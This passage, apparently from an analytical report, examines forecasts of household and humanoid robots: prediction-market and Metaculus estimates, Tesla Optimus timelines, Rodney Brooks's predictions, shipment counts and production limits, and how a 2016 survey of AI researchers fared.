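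The criteria also set no price limit. One trader noted that a single laboratory machine costing $1 million to run might count. Another thought "satisfaction among users" implied a robot people could buy or lease, and a third replied that any users outside the company would count. The market could therefore resolve "yes" without a commercially viable robot. Hiring a robot by the hour would presumably be enough. Live Science's *Have your say* mentions robot cleaners at $30 an hour, but Tau Robotics' cleaners would fail on autonomy because people steer them.

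A capable robot might also take years to reach ordinary homes. One trader expected suppliers to rent robots to restaurants and shopping malls first, because an hour of work is worth more there than in a home. On this view, households would wait until businesses had all the robots they wanted, perhaps for decades. That seems too pessimistic, since companies are already selling robots to households, but a "yes" on Manifold could still come well before robots are widely used.

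### Why Manifold and Metaculus differ

Manifold's probability fell from 67% in January 2025 to 52% in July, and was 53% in November and 49% in December. The number of traders grew from 560 in January to 640 in December. When somebody asked why the probability hadn't risen over the past year, another trader replied that timelines had "extended in general".

To get a Metaculus figure for the same deadline, take the lower quartile of 24 April 2029 and the median of August 2032, which are about 3.31 years apart. The end of 2029 comes 0.69 years after the lower quartile, so the estimate is:

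25 + 25 × 0.69 / 3.31 ≈ 30%

The gap of about 20 points is too large for the straight-line assumption to explain. For the true Metaculus figure to be 49%, forecasters would need to have put almost a quarter of their probability into the last eight months of 2029 and almost none into the next two and a half years. The dates of the forecasts don't explain the gap either, because Manifold was at 53% in the same month as the Metaculus forecast. The criteria may differ in some details, but the two questions have nearly identical titles and both concern a robot that is "reliable and general".

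More likely, the difference comes from who answered and how each site combines their views. Fifty-three people is a small group. On Manifold, a few traders with a lot of play money can hold the price in place, because it can't move past a large order until other traders use that order up. One trader ordered 10,000 units of "yes" at 46% and said they would buy up to 70% if they had unlimited money. At another point, someone ordered 5,000 units of "no" at 55%. A third trader still felt confident but had run out of money to bet.

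Metaculus has a different weakness: some of its forecasts may be out of date. In the same November 2025 copy, the lower quartile for when a machine would match a kindergartner at building with LEGO was April 2025. Taken literally, this means forecasters gave a 25% chance that it had happened at least seven months earlier, although the question was still open. Some of them had probably not updated their answers for a while.

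In late 2025, forecasters put the chance of a robot meeting these criteria before 2030 at roughly 30% to 50%. Since then, Generalist and Physical Intelligence have released better models, and Sunday has tested its robot in 20 homes. Forecasters who saw those results may well now expect such a robot sooner.

### Easier and harder robots

Metaculus users have also answered forecasting questions about more specialised machines. *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) concerns a robotic arm that costs less than $1,000 in 2022 prices. *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) concerns a robot that can change a baby's diaper reliably, safely and without help. Several questions cover Tesla's humanoid, including *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers* (2024). *When will a humanoid robot be created that the general public judges* (2023) has the most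 demanding requirement, that people be unable to tell the robot from a human.

The last two columns of the table use the straight-line method again, and give only a limit where the year falls outside the quartiles.

| Event | Source and date of copy | Forecasters | Median | Quartiles | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine matches a kindergartner at LEGO | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | 219 | Mar 2027 | Apr 2025 to Jan 2030 | Over 75% | Over 75% |
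| Tesla robots available to US consumers | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | 161 | May 2029 | Jul 2027 to Jun 2033 | 60% | Over 75% |
| General-purpose arm under $1,000 | Metaculus, Dec 2024 | 32 | Dec 2031 | Feb 2028 to Sep 2039 | 44% | 63% |
| Reliable, general household robot | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | 53 | Aug 2032 | Apr 2029 to Jun 2038 | 38% | 64% |
| Diaper-changing robot on sale | Metaculus, Dec 2024 | 17 | Jun 2040 | May 2033 to Dec 2060 | Under 25% | 34% |
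| Humanoid that passes for human | Metaculus, Dec 2024 | 63 | 2050 | 2037 to 2073 | Under 25% | Under 25% |

Forecasters expected the diaper robot about eight years after the household robot. The gap makes sense because a robot that fails at 5% of its chores may still be worth having, but nobody would accept that rate of accidents with a baby. The diaper robot also has to be on sale to the public. Forecasters gave a 5% chance that it won't be on sale before 2100, and a 13% chance that the humanoid that passes for human won't arrive by then.

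By November 2025, the medians for the arm and the diaper robot had moved to July 2032 and July 2041, about seven and thirteen months later than in the table. Each question had gained only one forecaster by then, so the shifts could reflect one or two people's opinions, though they fit the fall on Manifold over the same year.

The Tesla question is only about when the robot goes on sale. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would "probably" sell humanoids to the public by the end of 2027, according to TechCentral's *From care homes to production lines, the robots are coming*. Two months earlier, the Metaculus quartiles implied about a 31% chance of this happening by that date. Forecasters gave Tesla an 18% chance of being able to mass-produce humanoids by then, and had given China a 95% chance of managing it by the end of 2025.

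Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, asks whether a robot could cook in an arbitrary kitchen before 2030. In October 2024, 296 users gave it a 27% chance. A copy of the question on Manifold stood at 24% in September 2025, though with only 12 traders. The Manifold version requires a public demonstration in at least three kitchens absent from the robot's training, with at least twenty non-trivial dishes and a failure rate of no more than 1%. Testers would need about 300 successful dishes in a row to be 95% confident of a failure rate that low. A chance of one in four looks generous, since Rivière and Denain still placed this skill at the early research stage in 2026.

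### The $20,000 robot

The most recent forecast comes from a Metaculus question on whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be commercially available for less than $20,000 before 2030. Forecasters put the probability at about 45% in November 2025, when 72 had answered, and at 74% in July 2026, when 112 had.

That is much higher than either forecast for a household robot by the same deadline, but the two events have little in common. The $20,000 question requires the robot to be on sale within a price limit, to be general-purpose and to have some ability to learn from video. It doesn't set a success rate, list any chores or require the robot to work in homes it has never seen. A small humanoid sold to universities for $15,000 might well count if it could watch a film of somebody stacking blocks and then copy them, even if it could never clean a kitchen.

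Price is already less of an obstacle than ability. Many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than $20,000, according to the factors listed beside the forecast. The laundry-folding robot Isaac 0 is cheap enough but has too few skills to be general-purpose. 1X's Neo costs exactly $20,000, so it would narrowly miss the limit. Its price is also a poor guide to its usefulness. According to a headline on Fortune's *Home robots* page, a humanoid at that price will do chores "but it still needs help".

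Physical Intelligence's π0.7 announcement is one reason given for a higher probability, so some of the rise probably reflects real progress. Another is uncertainty about the resolution criteria, presumably because a lenient reading would let more robots qualify. The need for people to control robots remotely while teaching them complex tasks is a reason for a lower probability.

The question could also give a misleading "no". An excellent household robot priced at $25,000 would not qualify, even if many families wanted to buy one.

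### Would millions of homes buy one?

Sales forecasts give a rough check on the dates. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031. In October 2025 the median of 23 forecasts was 3.47 million. An earlier version, which closed in November 2024 with 17 forecasters, had a median of 4.7 million and quartiles of 1.6 million and 11.3 million.

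Bank of America expects far fewer. It projects that companies will ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, as Fortune (2026) reports. If shipments grow at a steady rate between those two figures, they add up to about 2.4 million over the five years. The Metaculus median for homes alone is over a million higher, even though that total covers humanoids for every use, including in factories and laboratories.

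The sales forecast is also hard to reconcile with the household-robot forecast, since Metaculus users didn't think a reliable machine would be more likely than not until 2032. Both could be right if millions of families paid thousands of dollars each before then for robots that often failed, perhaps with remote operators to help. But the 3.47 million figure is probably too high, given how few people forecast on either question.

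### Household robots in the LEAP scenarios

In the first wave of its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described three possible worlds at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and household robots were one detail among many. The institute published the results in a white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

Even in the slow scenario, robots can make a cup of coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, but they are slower than most people, need a consistent environment and sometimes need human guidance. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. According to the Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert's answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves about 49% for moderate.

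These percentages are panellists' estimates of what share of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The Institute at first mistakenly presented them as probabilities. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake. The pseudonymous writer titotal then showed, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, how much a probability and a vote share can differ.

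Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the vote share is:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

If she had instead predicted a 23% vote share, with the same opinion of her colleagues, her own probability of rapid progress would be only about 5%. An expert who trusted the panel completely would give the same number for the vote share and the probability. So the published 23% can't be compared with a probability such as Musk's "~100%" for AI smarter than all humans combined by 2030.

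It is also unclear which question respondents thought they were answering. The text was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later said he had misread it. Titotal suspects that many others did too, and concludes that nobody can be sure how to interpret the results.

The Institute corrected the white paper and its announcement. The paper had given "a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario, but now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose that scenario. The Institute defended the question, saying it can score a forecast of votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger of the Institute said the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rests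 on several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepted that scoreable questions are useful, but would have asked for a plain probability as well. Asking for both would have been better, because readers mostly want to know what the experts believe.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario isn't slow, and put the chance that AI will have the abilities it describes by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. Bouchard's example was household robots. Metaculus users didn't expect a general household robot until 2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst thought one was about a decade away. Experts surveyed in 2020 and 2021 had predicted that machines could take over 47% of the time spent washing dishes within ten years. If the least ambitious option already assumes a lot of progress, respondents may treat that much progress as normal and raise their answers.

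The robot comparison is weaker than it looks because Metaculus users were forecasting a harder event. Their robot must do five chores in all sorts of homes with few failures, while the slow scenario's robot only has to make coffee and do dishes, in a consistent environment and with some help. A Metaculus median of 2032 is therefore compatible with a high probability of the slow scenario's robot by 2030. Physical Intelligence's robots already make espresso, and Figure's can load a dishwasher, except for the cutlery. The slow scenario's robot now looks close to what companies can demonstrate.

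The scenarios as a whole may still have raised people's answers, because anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario could choose it as the best match but couldn't say how much less they expected. Each scenario also combines robots with novels, software and medicine, so an expert could choose "moderate" because of its software predictions while expecting robots to stay clumsy. None of the three percentages can therefore be used as a forecast for household robots.

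The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a later LEAP wave covered robotics directly and that the LEAP website lists all questions and forecasts. The early waves included one measurable question about machines that work among people, on the share of American rideshare trips provided by self-driving cars. That share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. The median expert expected it to reach 20% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 12%. A self-driving taxi does only one job, so even 20% would be weak evidence about a robot that has to do five.

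## What dates do robot makers, roboticists and analysts give, and how have their earlier dates fared?

Robot makers usually announce a year without a probability, so the best way to judge a new date is to check whether the same person's earlier dates were met. Elon Musk has announced many such dates. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, he said customers would "probably be able to get Optimus in about a year", according to Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*. Tesla announced Optimus, a humanoid robot, in 2021.

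### Tesla's dates for Optimus

At the same meeting, Musk put production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 and the first deliveries outside Tesla around the end of that year, according to 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*. In January he had also named the end of 2027, but for sales to the public. The date has therefore held for almost a year, while the intended first customers have changed. Tesla said on an earnings call in October that it planned to start with companies that need dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock work done, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Households would come later, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026). Delivering an Optimus to a factory in December 2027 would meet the newer target but not the January one.

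| Musk spoke in | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed a walking prototype in September 2022 |
| April 2024 | Possible sales outside Tesla by the end of 2025 | No outside sales by December 2026 |
| July 2024 | "Hopefully" high production for other companies in 2026 | No outside deliveries by December 2026 |
| March 2025 | About 5,000 robots built in 2025 | Tesla never announced reaching that number |
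| January 2026 | Probable sale to the public by the end of 2027 | Still open, but companies now come first |

Musk was right about the prototype, but Tesla missed the later dates that have already passed. He now warns that mass-producing Optimus is much harder than building prototypes, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026).

Tesla almost certainly fell well short of 5,000 robots in 2025. In its shareholder letter for the third quarter of 2026, the company called the robots from its new line in Fremont, California, its first "production-quality bots". It still hasn't said how many it has built there, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*. Musk blames some of the delay on China's export curbs on motor magnets, which set the programme back two or three months. "We had robots with no arms," he said, according to Teslarati's *Why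 Elon Musk's target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*. But a three-month delay would have moved the 5,000 robots to spring 2026, and Tesla only started its high-volume line that autumn, so the magnet shortage can't explain most of the delay.

Tesla plans to fit its robot with a new chip, the AI5, in about April 2027, and expects to mass-produce it in the second quarter. Engineers are still changing parts of the robot's design, and Musk expects them to finish work on its reliability and service life by the end of 2027, when deliveries are also supposed to start. Any design delay would therefore push deliveries into 2028. Musk calls the hands "shockingly difficult" because they have to combine force with precision, and because touch sensors tend to wear out after a few thousand uses.

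Tesla designed the Fremont line to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Musk says it will take at least a year to reach that rate, perhaps a little longer. The company reportedly aims to make more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 a week in a year would mean doubling output every 2.8 months. That seems inconsistent with Musk's warning that production will grow very slowly at first.

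High output wouldn't necessarily mean high sales either. Tesla wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots for an "Optimus Academy", to practise tasks and supply training data. At 1,000 a week, the academy would take up the first ten to twenty weeks of production, so a forecast that Tesla would build 10,000 humanoids in 2027 could come true before the company had sold any.

Musk's dates for Tesla's self-driving software are no more reliable, even at short range. In January 2026 he expected European and Chinese approval in February. In December he was hoping for both that month, so his one-month forecast was off by at least ten months. This is weak evidence about Optimus, because Tesla doesn't control when regulators decide. But it does suggest that we shouldn't trust a date from Musk just because it is close.

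### How likely is a promised date?

Musk's "probably" gives no figure, but we can get a rough one from his record with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of success when there have been few attempts. After s successes in n attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Musk missed all three of his earlier dates for production or sales, so s is 0 and n is 3, which gives 1/5, or 20%.

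I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number, and neither should a reader who sees 20% elsewhere.

The rule treats the three misses as independent, but one problem, such as the hands, could have caused them all. Tesla also now has a working production line and only a year to go. So the chance that some outside company receives an Optimus by the end of 2027 is probably well above 20%. A sale to the public by then is less likely. In November 2025 the Metaculus quartiles implied about a 31% chance of a public sale by that date, which looks high now that Tesla plans to supply companies first.

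Musk also has reasons to name early dates. He told shareholders that Optimus could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, though he called this a rough guess. The company still earns most of its money from electric cars, and it delivered 2% fewer in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Investors nevertheless valued Tesla at about $1.68 trillion on the day of the meeting. Much of that value presumably depends on its plans for robots and driverless taxis.

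Jensen Huang has a similar interest, since his company Nvidia sells chips to robot makers. In January 2026 he said that robots with human-level abilities would arrive within the year. By early December no company had shown one that could do ordinary housework as well as a person, and Stanford's AI Index reported that humanoids failed at about 88% of household tasks. His forecast could still count as correct if he meant a single skill, such as walking.

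The head of one humanoid robot company made the boldest claim, that its robots would be in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks reports this in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* and replies that no technology has ever spread nearly that fast.

### Two years or ten

At the Boao Forum for Asia in March 2026, Chinese industry figures disagreed widely about when humanoid robots would have their "ChatGPT moment", a breakthrough that leads to mass adoption. Wang Xiaogang, who chairs Daxiao Robotics, said it could come in as little as two years, because simulation would help companies produce far more training data. Shao Hao of the phone maker Vivo's robotics lab thought it would take closer to a decade, because such data is hard to collect cheaply. Shen Dou of Baidu gave no date but said there was "still a long way to go", according to CNA's *When will humanoid robots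 go mainstream?*

Wang, who runs a robotics company, gave the earliest date. That would fit a pattern of optimism among robot makers, but three people are too few to show one. He and Shao agree on the obstacle but differ on how well simulated practice can replace real practice. So far, simulated practice has worked better for walking than for handling objects, which favours Shao's date, at least for chores.

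Both forecasts are hard to score because the panellists expected progress to come gradually, one industry at a time, rather than through a single breakthrough. In 2028, Wang might say that robots in pharmacies were the moment he predicted, while Shao might say that it had not arrived because few homes had a robot.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks's dates are much easier to check. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his labels, "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, "BY 2030" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he takes to end in 2050.

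His main predictions about robots are:

| Event | Brooks's date |
|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home, in a lab | NET 2026 |
| The same robot as an expensive product | NET 2030 |
| The same robot as an affordable product | NET 2035 |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 |
| Robot that carries parcels from a van into the house, in regular use | NET 2028 |
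| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 |

In mid-2026, 18 months early, Brooks declared the predictions about elderly care and parcels correct because nobody had shown a reliable version of either. He also thinks his dates for the home robot may be too early. He says companies film their robots in "homes" with wide, clear walkways, while real homes have steps, clutter and narrow gaps.

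In 2025 he added predictions for the decade to January 2036. He expects robot dexterity to improve a lot, but predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands". He also predicts that walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to stand near unless somebody invents a new kind of mechanism.

Brooks concludes that his predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. But "no earlier than" (NET) predictions are easy to get right. His NET 2028 date for robots that help elderly people out of bed would still be correct if robots first did this in 2070 or never did. The date shows that Brooks thought this very unlikely before 2028, but not when he expected it to happen.

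His "BY" dates are a harder test, because he can be wrong in either direction. He said space companies would be taking tourists on suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, and they aren't. He expected a major city to reserve part of its streets for driverless cars by 2031, and now says that prediction is in grave danger. He also predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and counts this as correct because of large language models, though he admits he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date.

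Driverless taxis are the best argument that Brooks's dates are too late. In 2018 he predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. Many of Waymo's customers in San Francisco would say they already have one. Brooks objects that Waymo's staff remotely instruct cars that get stuck, and that gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. He also says that a Waymo recently dropped him somewhere other than his house. He wants to count his prediction as accurate if a service that appears to disprove it relies on hidden human help.

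Brooks doesn't always judge his predictions in the way that favors him. For his prediction that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 big US cities before 2028, he decided to count services with remote help, which made the prediction more likely to fail. The same dispute over remote help will probably arise with home robots. An owner might be delighted with a robot that calls an operator twice a day, but Brooks wouldn't count it as autonomous.

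Brooks has also underestimated how fast hardware can spread. He didn't foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which launched 46 times in its first eight years and 582 times in its first sixteen. He calculates this growth at 38% a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology. Shipments of humanoid robots have recently grown many times faster, though from a tiny base.

He also has a commercial interest, because his company Robust AI sells wheeled warehouse robots and he may gain if customers doubt humanoids. Still, he publishes his predictions with dates and reviews them every year, which few robot makers do.

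### How many humanoids companies ship, and who buys them

Epoch AI estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. For the first half of 2026, the available counts disagree widely:

- Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, puts shipments at over 22,000.
- The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026).
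- Frost & Sullivan, another research firm, counted 36,000 sales worth $540 million, the same article says. That is about $15,000 per robot.

The highest count is over 60% above the lowest, even though these are past figures, not forecasts. The firms probably define humanoids differently, but they agree that the industry is mostly Chinese. IDC attributes 77.9% of the half-year's shipments to China, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

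A third firm, Counterpoint, counted over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). That leaves about 22,000 for the first half, so if shipments grew at a steady rate, they rose about 29% a quarter and doubled roughly every eight months. Epoch AI's doubling time for 2022 to 2025 was six months, so growth may be slowing a little.

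Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 could prove right or badly wrong, depending on which of these counts is used. On Counterpoint's count, companies would have to ship 52,000 in the fourth quarter, more than three times as many as in the third, so the forecast will almost certainly turn out too high. On Frost & Sullivan's count, they would need to ship 54,000 in the second half after 36,000 in the first, which is quite possible.

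None of the firms says what share of humanoids customers bought for the work the robots do. The best evidence is Counterpoint's account of the third quarter, summarised in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Most of the growth in shipments came from theme parks, shops, reception desks and other public places. AGIBOT, the largest maker with 28.8% of shipments, expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Unitree had 26.1%, and its customers mostly want small numbers of robots for research and entertainment. Factories and warehouses are still testing humanoids, though Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

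A robot that greets visitors earns money, but it needs little of the dexterity that chores require. Galbot's robots come closer to ordinary work. The company has moved a pharmacy project with the delivery firm Meituan from a pilot into daily use in shops. The best available number for factory work is a target from UBTech, the third-largest maker, which aims to ship 5,000 of its Walker S industrial humanoids in 2026. If world shipments keep growing at 29% a quarter, they will total about 59,000 for the year, and UBTech's 5,000 would be 8% or 9% of them.

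Frost & Sullivan found that revenue from production work was growing faster than revenue from entertainment, research or data collection. This doesn't contradict Counterpoint, because a small market can grow fastest in percentage terms while a larger one adds more robots.

### What analysts expect for 2030, 2035 and 2050

IDC forecasts more than 750,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million. In early 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast 1.4 million shipments in 2035, with sales of $38 billion, up from its earlier forecast of $6 billion. A sixfold revision within a couple of years shows how uncertain the 2035 forecasts were, and the newer forecasts for 2030 suggest that analysts have become even more optimistic.

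At Frost & Sullivan's average price of $15,000, IDC's 750,000 robots would bring in about $11 billion, roughly as much as robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers do now. So the forecast doesn't require a robot that can run a household. But theme parks, reception desks and laboratories are unlikely to buy 750,000 humanoids a year, so the forecast depends on trials in factories and warehouses going well enough for them to buy a large share.

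Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2050 depends much more on what robots can do. In 2025 the bank projected that more than a billion humanoids would be in use by 2050, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s. If each lasted ten years, companies would have to make 100 million a year just to replace old ones, more than the number of cars made worldwide today. Demand could reach that scale only if robots can do a large part of the world's manual work. If they can't, most of the billion robots in the forecast wouldn't be bought.

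How a forecast fares also depends on which machines the analyst counts. In 2015 Juniper Research forecast that one US household in ten would own a robot by 2020. Juniper mostly meant machines with a single job, such as robot vacuum cleaners, and for those the forecast was reasonable, though it would sound absurd for humanoids. A company that Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and Epoch AI estimates that the world made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners. The humanoid company's forecast of "10% of US households by 2030" uses the same percentage for a machine that costs far more and hardly works yet.

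### How fast could production grow?

In April 2026, Epoch AI analyzed how many humanoids the world could be making by the end of 2030. It assumed that robots would become able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited.

**Growth in past emergencies.** Epoch AI looked at products that countries suddenly needed in large numbers. American output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold during it. Soviet tank output went from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. Epoch AI assumes that humanoid production will be doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when it will have reached about 200,000 a year. Doubling every nine months means growing 2.52-fold a year, so three years of emergency growth would give:

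200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million a year

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million a year

Epoch AI rounds this to between 10 and 30 million. These cases may be too optimistic for robots, because wartime governments could order whole industries to switch products. But a machine that could replace most manual workers might attract far more money than any of the products in the comparison.

A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can take six to ten months. Tesla chose conversion in Fremont, where it cleared out an old car line in 46 days.

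The scarcest humanoid parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that make a motor's rotation slower and stronger, while cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Tesla's million-a-year Optimus line in Fremont would need twice the current world supply if each robot used six. Dexterous hands add many small motors and gears, and could triple the number of reducers per robot.

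Epoch AI expects current expansion plans to at least quadruple the supply of reducers by 2030, and thinks supply could grow 10- to 30-fold in an emergency. It concludes that the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

The forecasts from IDC and Bank of America can be checked against these limits, starting from 59,000 shipments in 2026. The last column divides the number of planetary reducers needed, at six per robot, by current world production.

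| Path from 2026 to 2030 | Growth per year | Doubling time | Humanoids in 2030 | Reducers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC's forecast | 1.9-fold | 13 months | 750,000 | 1.5 times |
| Bank of America's forecast | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 1.2 million | 2.4 times |
| Recent growth continues | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 3.8 million | 8 times |
| 2022 to 2025 growth continues | 4-fold | 6 months | 15 million | 30 times |

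Both forecasts require less than the fourfold increase in reducers that Epoch AI expects even without an emergency, and both could still come true if growth slowed considerably from its recent rate. If shipments in 2030 fall short, it will probably be because too few customers found the robots worth buying.

Tesla's long-term plans are harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. Musk wants the Optimus factory Tesla is building in Texas to make 10 million robots a year. Based on the floor space an American humanoid factory needs, Epoch AI calculates that this would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's existing Texas plant. Tesla would have to fit its production lines into far less space than anyone has, or build much more factory space.

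The claim about 10% of US households is even less plausible. The United States has about 130 million households, so reaching 10% would take 13 million humanoids. If production rose to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, total output by then would be fewer than 5 million. Even if production reached 10 million a year, the total would probably be around 10 million, and that would have to cover factories, warehouses and homes worldwide.

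## Which narrow tasks has AI mastered, and did forecasters see it coming?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI in mathematics and programming and overestimated robots at manual work. AI systems can now score at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, write a good school essay and beat professionals at poker, but no robot can fold a pile of clothes as fast as a shop assistant. A 2016 survey is the best check on such forecasts because it asked about 32 separate tasks and ten years have now passed since then.

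### The 2016 survey, ten years on

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. At least 24 considered each milestone. Some gave the years by which the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others gave the probability that it would be feasible by fixed years. The two wordings should have produced the same forecasts but didn't, so Grace and colleagues averaged over them. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the group's forecast.

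Respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being feasible by mid-2026. If their forecasts were well calibrated, about half the milestones should arrive before their median dates and half after, so respondents were not predicting that all 20 would be feasible by then.

The table covers twelve of the milestones, in order of median date.

| Milestone | Human standard | Median | What had happened by late 2026 | Result |
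|---|---|---|---|---|
| New levels of Angry Birds | Best players | 2019 | People still played better in the early 2020s | Late |
| World Series of Poker | Good enough to win | 2020 | A program beat top professionals in 2019, though not at the tournament | Slightly early |
| Folding laundry | Median clothing-shop employee, in quality and speed | 2022 | Robots fold well but too slowly | Late |
| StarCraft II | Best players | 2022 | A program outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 | Disputed |
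| Translation | Fluent amateur | 2024 | Language models do this for most popular languages | About on time |
| Telephone banking | Human operators, without annoying customers more | 2024 | Bots handle many calls, but banks still need staff | Disputed |
| Assembling any LEGO set | None stated | 2024 | No robot has shown it can | Late |
| All Atari games | Professional game testers | 2025 | A program beat the standard human scores on 57 games in 2020 | 5 years early |
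| High-school history essay | High grades | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 | 3 years early |
| 5 km race on two legs | Fastest runners | 2028 | A humanoid ran further at a faster pace in April 2026 | 2 years early |
| Putnam mathematics contest | Best entrants | 2050 | A model beat the top human score on a past paper in 2025 | 25 years early |
| Mathematics research | Publishable in top journals | 2059 | Models have solved important open problems | Disputed |

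Nine of these milestones had median dates before the end of 2026. AI was early on three, about on time on one and late on three, and the other two are debatable. This is close to the even split between early and late that well-calibrated forecasts would produce. The respondents' forecasts were much worse for mathematics, which they expected to take decades. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human entrant scored 90.

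The 5 km race is the surprise among the physical tasks. A humanoid made by the phone company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. At that pace, about 2 minutes 23 seconds per kilometre, it would finish 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than the human road record of about 12 minutes 49 seconds. Nobody has staged the race against the fastest runners that the milestone requires, but it would be hard to argue that a robot capable of winning it isn't feasible.

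The laundry milestone is late, but robots would probably meet its standard for quality. Sunday's robot folded 99.1% of garments successfully, though it took a median of more than two minutes per garment, which is slower than a shop assistant.

Whether the disputed milestones have been met mostly depends on how literally one reads them. The survey's StarCraft II milestone requires regularly beating the very best players, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank without doing so. In telephone banking, a bot has to handle unusual requests without annoying people. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after it introduced a voice bot, then withdrew them in August 2025 and admitted it still needed the staff.

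Mathematics research is the hardest to judge. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) takes it as established that language models can solve important open problems. But the 2016 milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems itself, and to do so routinely, so a strict reader could still argue that AI falls short. Even so, nobody would now defend 2059 as the median date.

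Researchers had begun to revise these dates by 2019, when Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put similar questions to 296 of them (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The median date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller was 2034, compared with 2059 for the 2016 group. Grace and colleagues had reported 2049 for the same 2016 group, presumably because they combined the answers differently, so the choice of method alone can move a median by ten years. The 2019 respondents also gave an earlier date for the LEGO task, which made that forecast less accurate.

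### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

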